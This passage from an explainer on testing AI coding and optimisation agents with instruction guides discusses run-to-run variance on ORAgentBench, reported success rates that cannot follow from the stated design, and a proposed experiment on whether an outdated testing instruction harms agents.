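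Chance is another possible explanation. The gain on the hard tasks amounts to about one task, and results can vary a great deal between runs with the same setup. Li, Cai and colleagues separately ran another agent three times with nothing changed. It passed 47 of the 107 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times, so the outcome varied on 33. When three runs disagree on a task, two of the three pairs of runs differ, so any two runs differed on 22 tasks on average. It would therefore not be surprising if some passes turned into failures even when the guide stayed the same.

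The success rates for expert skills also don't match the description of the experiment. With one run per task, a 59.8% success rate on 32 easy tasks would mean 19.1 tasks were solved, which is impossible, and the other two rates have the same problem.

The agent relied mostly on one of the nine skills, a general workflow that it opened on 105 tasks. It opened a skill for a particular method, such as routing, on only 35 tasks. The trial therefore mainly tested general procedural advice, whereas the flood-risk skill named the right distribution to use.

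### Guides that no longer fit

With enough tasks and repeated runs, trials like these can measure whether a guide changes the success rate and the cost per solved task. They seldom test robustness, because the researchers change the guide but keep the tasks the same. The easy and hard groups in ORAgentBench contain different problems rather than familiar and shifted versions of the same problems, so they can't be used to calculate D as defined earlier.

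Agents follow specific instructions closely, so an outdated instruction could do damage. The opshin warning would make a good test of this. An experimenter could speed up the test suite so that it runs in 20 seconds, then set a task in which a careless change breaks a distant part of the program. An agent that followed the old warning would run only a few tests and might miss the fault, while an agent with no instruction file would be more likely to run them all. Running both agents on the original and altered versions of the project would give the four success rates needed for D, and recording the cost would show whether the warning still saved money.
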